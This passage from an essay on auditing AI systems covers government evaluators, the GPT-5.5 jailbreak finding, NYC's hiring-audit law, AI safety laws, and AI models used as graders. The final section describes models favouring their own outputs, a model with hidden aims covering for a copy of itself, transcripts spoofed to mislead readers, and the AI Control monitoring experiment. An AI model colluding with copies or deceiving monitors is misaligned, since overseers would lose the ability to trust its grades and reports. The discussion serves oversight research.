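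### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need developers as customers, and it can sometimes see classified information about threats. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 showed the limits of what such an institute can do. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round the safeguards.

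OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not verify this properly, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's account. Transformer accepts that the fix may have worked, but objects that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute and decided by itself to release the model.

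Governments can also interfere with their own evaluators. Transformer repeats a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct its AI centre, then reversed the decision as he was starting the job. The reversal might please people who worry about capture by developers more than those who worry about political control. Either way, whoever leads the centre will know that the department can easily replace them.

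Auditors general have more protection because they report to a legislature, not to the ministers whose departments they examine. In Ontario, this extra check worked. The Auditor General made public the scribes' errors that the procurement agency had largely ignored. She could do this without knowing more about AI than the people she was checking, because she had their records and the authority to publish what was in them.

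### Who audits the auditors of AI?

In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the first broad survey of people who audit AI systems. They listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations doing such audits or directly relevant work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found no agreed definition of an AI audit and few standards for judging one. Without these, they argued, a company's claim to have had its product audited is hard to verify and may make harm more likely.

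The survey recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, and that auditors disclose the main parts of their findings so that others can review them. It also recommended that companies tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and suggested that someone evaluate and perhaps accredit the auditors. Its three authors were part of the field they were describing and would probably gain from a law requiring audits, but accreditation and review by other auditors would expose their own work to criticism.

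New York City tried part of this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent audit for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool picks good workers.

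To test compliance with the law, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool did not count, or might be ignoring the law.

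In this scheme the auditors check the employers' tools, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checks whether employers have complied. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, checked the department's work and reported in December 2025 that it had received two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, and had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and about three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

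The department mostly waited for complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. The comptroller's staff did better by rechecking the same companies, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The 17 cases the staff found were only potential violations, because they could not always tell whether the law applied. No one at any of these layers checked whether the audits themselves were any good.

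In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that an audit should give the people it examines a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. She warns against splitting these purposes into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". New York's law did little for either purpose, which helps to explain what went wrong. Employers risked almost nothing by ignoring it, and an applicant who managed to find an audit would see a list of ratios with nothing to indicate which ones should worry her.

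### What the law requires of outside evaluation

The laws on the most advanced models are newer, and they ask less of outside evaluators than one might expect:

| Rule | Must a developer use outside evaluators? | Who learns about the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Yes, for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, which receives the developer's report on the model |
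| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No | The public, since large developers must say how far third-party evaluators were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027) | No | The public, under rules that largely follow California's |

The European code is the strictest of them on paper. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception could matter a lot in a field this small. Signatories also commit not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

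SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer can comply with SB 53 by truthfully stating that it used no outside evaluators. Readers can judge the developer by that statement, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it is false, but the law does not give evaluators a right of access.

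A bill in Illinois, HB 4705/SB 3261, would build on the California and New York laws by adding verification that companies comply with their own safety policies. Transformer reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, endorsed the bill in 2026. Such verification would be closer to an audit in the strict sense, with the company's published policy as the standard. It would also give companies a reason to write vague policies, which are easier to comply with.

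The EU's Digital Services Act does require outside audits. Every year the largest online platforms and search engines must pay an independent auditor to check whether they meet their obligations. The auditor must not have sold the company certain other services in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. These are sensible rules against obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat.

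Neither the European code nor the two state laws creates a body to inspect evaluators' work. If an outside evaluator tested a leading model carelessly, a regulator might eventually notice, but no official has the job of checking regularly.

### When AI models do the checking

Evaluators increasingly have more material than people can read. Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Reading one every minute, day and night, would take a person about 900 years. So evaluators use AI models to read transcripts, pick out suspicious ones and grade the answers to test questions. Trust in the model being evaluated then depends partly on trust in the models used to evaluate it.

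Checking a grader becomes circular when the only reason to believe it is its own output or that of a model just like it. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes the same circle in software that detects misinformation. Its designers need to know that the method for selecting claims is reliable to know that the flagged claims are false, but they also need to know that those claims are false to know that the method is reliable. An evaluator that used Claude to grade Claude, and then asked Claude whether the grades looked right, would be in the same position.

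Models may favour themselves without planning to. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models tended to give their own writing higher scores than people gave it, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. A model with hidden aims might also deliberately overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. And a transcript can contain text meant to mislead its reader, as METR's investigators would have known from the spoofed transcripts they found at OpenAI.

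A model from another developer is often safer. But two graders, like two evaluators, can share mistakes, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were growing more alike as models became more capable.

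People can check a model's verdicts on transcripts by reading some of the transcripts themselves. They should choose these at random and judge each one before seeing the model's verdict, which might otherwise sway them. Reading only the transcripts that the model flags would reveal its false alarms but none of the problems it missed.

Suppose a model clears 10,000 transcripts, and people read a random 300 and find nothing wrong. They can be about 95% confident that the model missed problems in fewer than 1% of the transcripts, but nearly 100 could still be bad. If five of the 10,000 contained a serious problem, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of them. So spot checks are good evidence about common mistakes, such as misgrading answers to a medical exam, but weak evidence about rare ones.

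For rare problems, evaluators can hide known bad transcripts among ordinary ones and count how many the model catches. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues used a version of this in *AI Control* (2023), an experiment in which one copy of GPT-4 checked code written by another copy that might have inserted flaws on purpose. To discourage the copies from colluding, the researchers added code they already knew to be flawed. The monitoring copy could not distinguish the researchers' flaws from the other copy's, so it could not safely ignore any of them. The researchers also tried a weaker model, GPT-3.5, as the monitor because they had more reason to trust it.

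Testing an evaluator model with planted problems works only if they resemble real ones. A model that catches 45 of 50 planted lies may do much worse with a kind of lie that nobody thought to plant, or may recognise the planted ones as fakes. A weaker evaluator model is less likely to be scheming, but it is also less likely to understand what a stronger model is doing, and this problem gets worse as the tested models become more capable.

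An evaluator that uses AI to read transcripts should therefore say which model it used, who made it, how many transcripts people also read, and how often they disagreed with the model. It should also say if the developer under evaluation supplied the grader. Some buyers can check the grading themselves. If an evaluator used an AI model to mark the scribes' notes, the hospital buyer's own doctors could mark a few dozen of them in an afternoon and see whether they agreed with the model.
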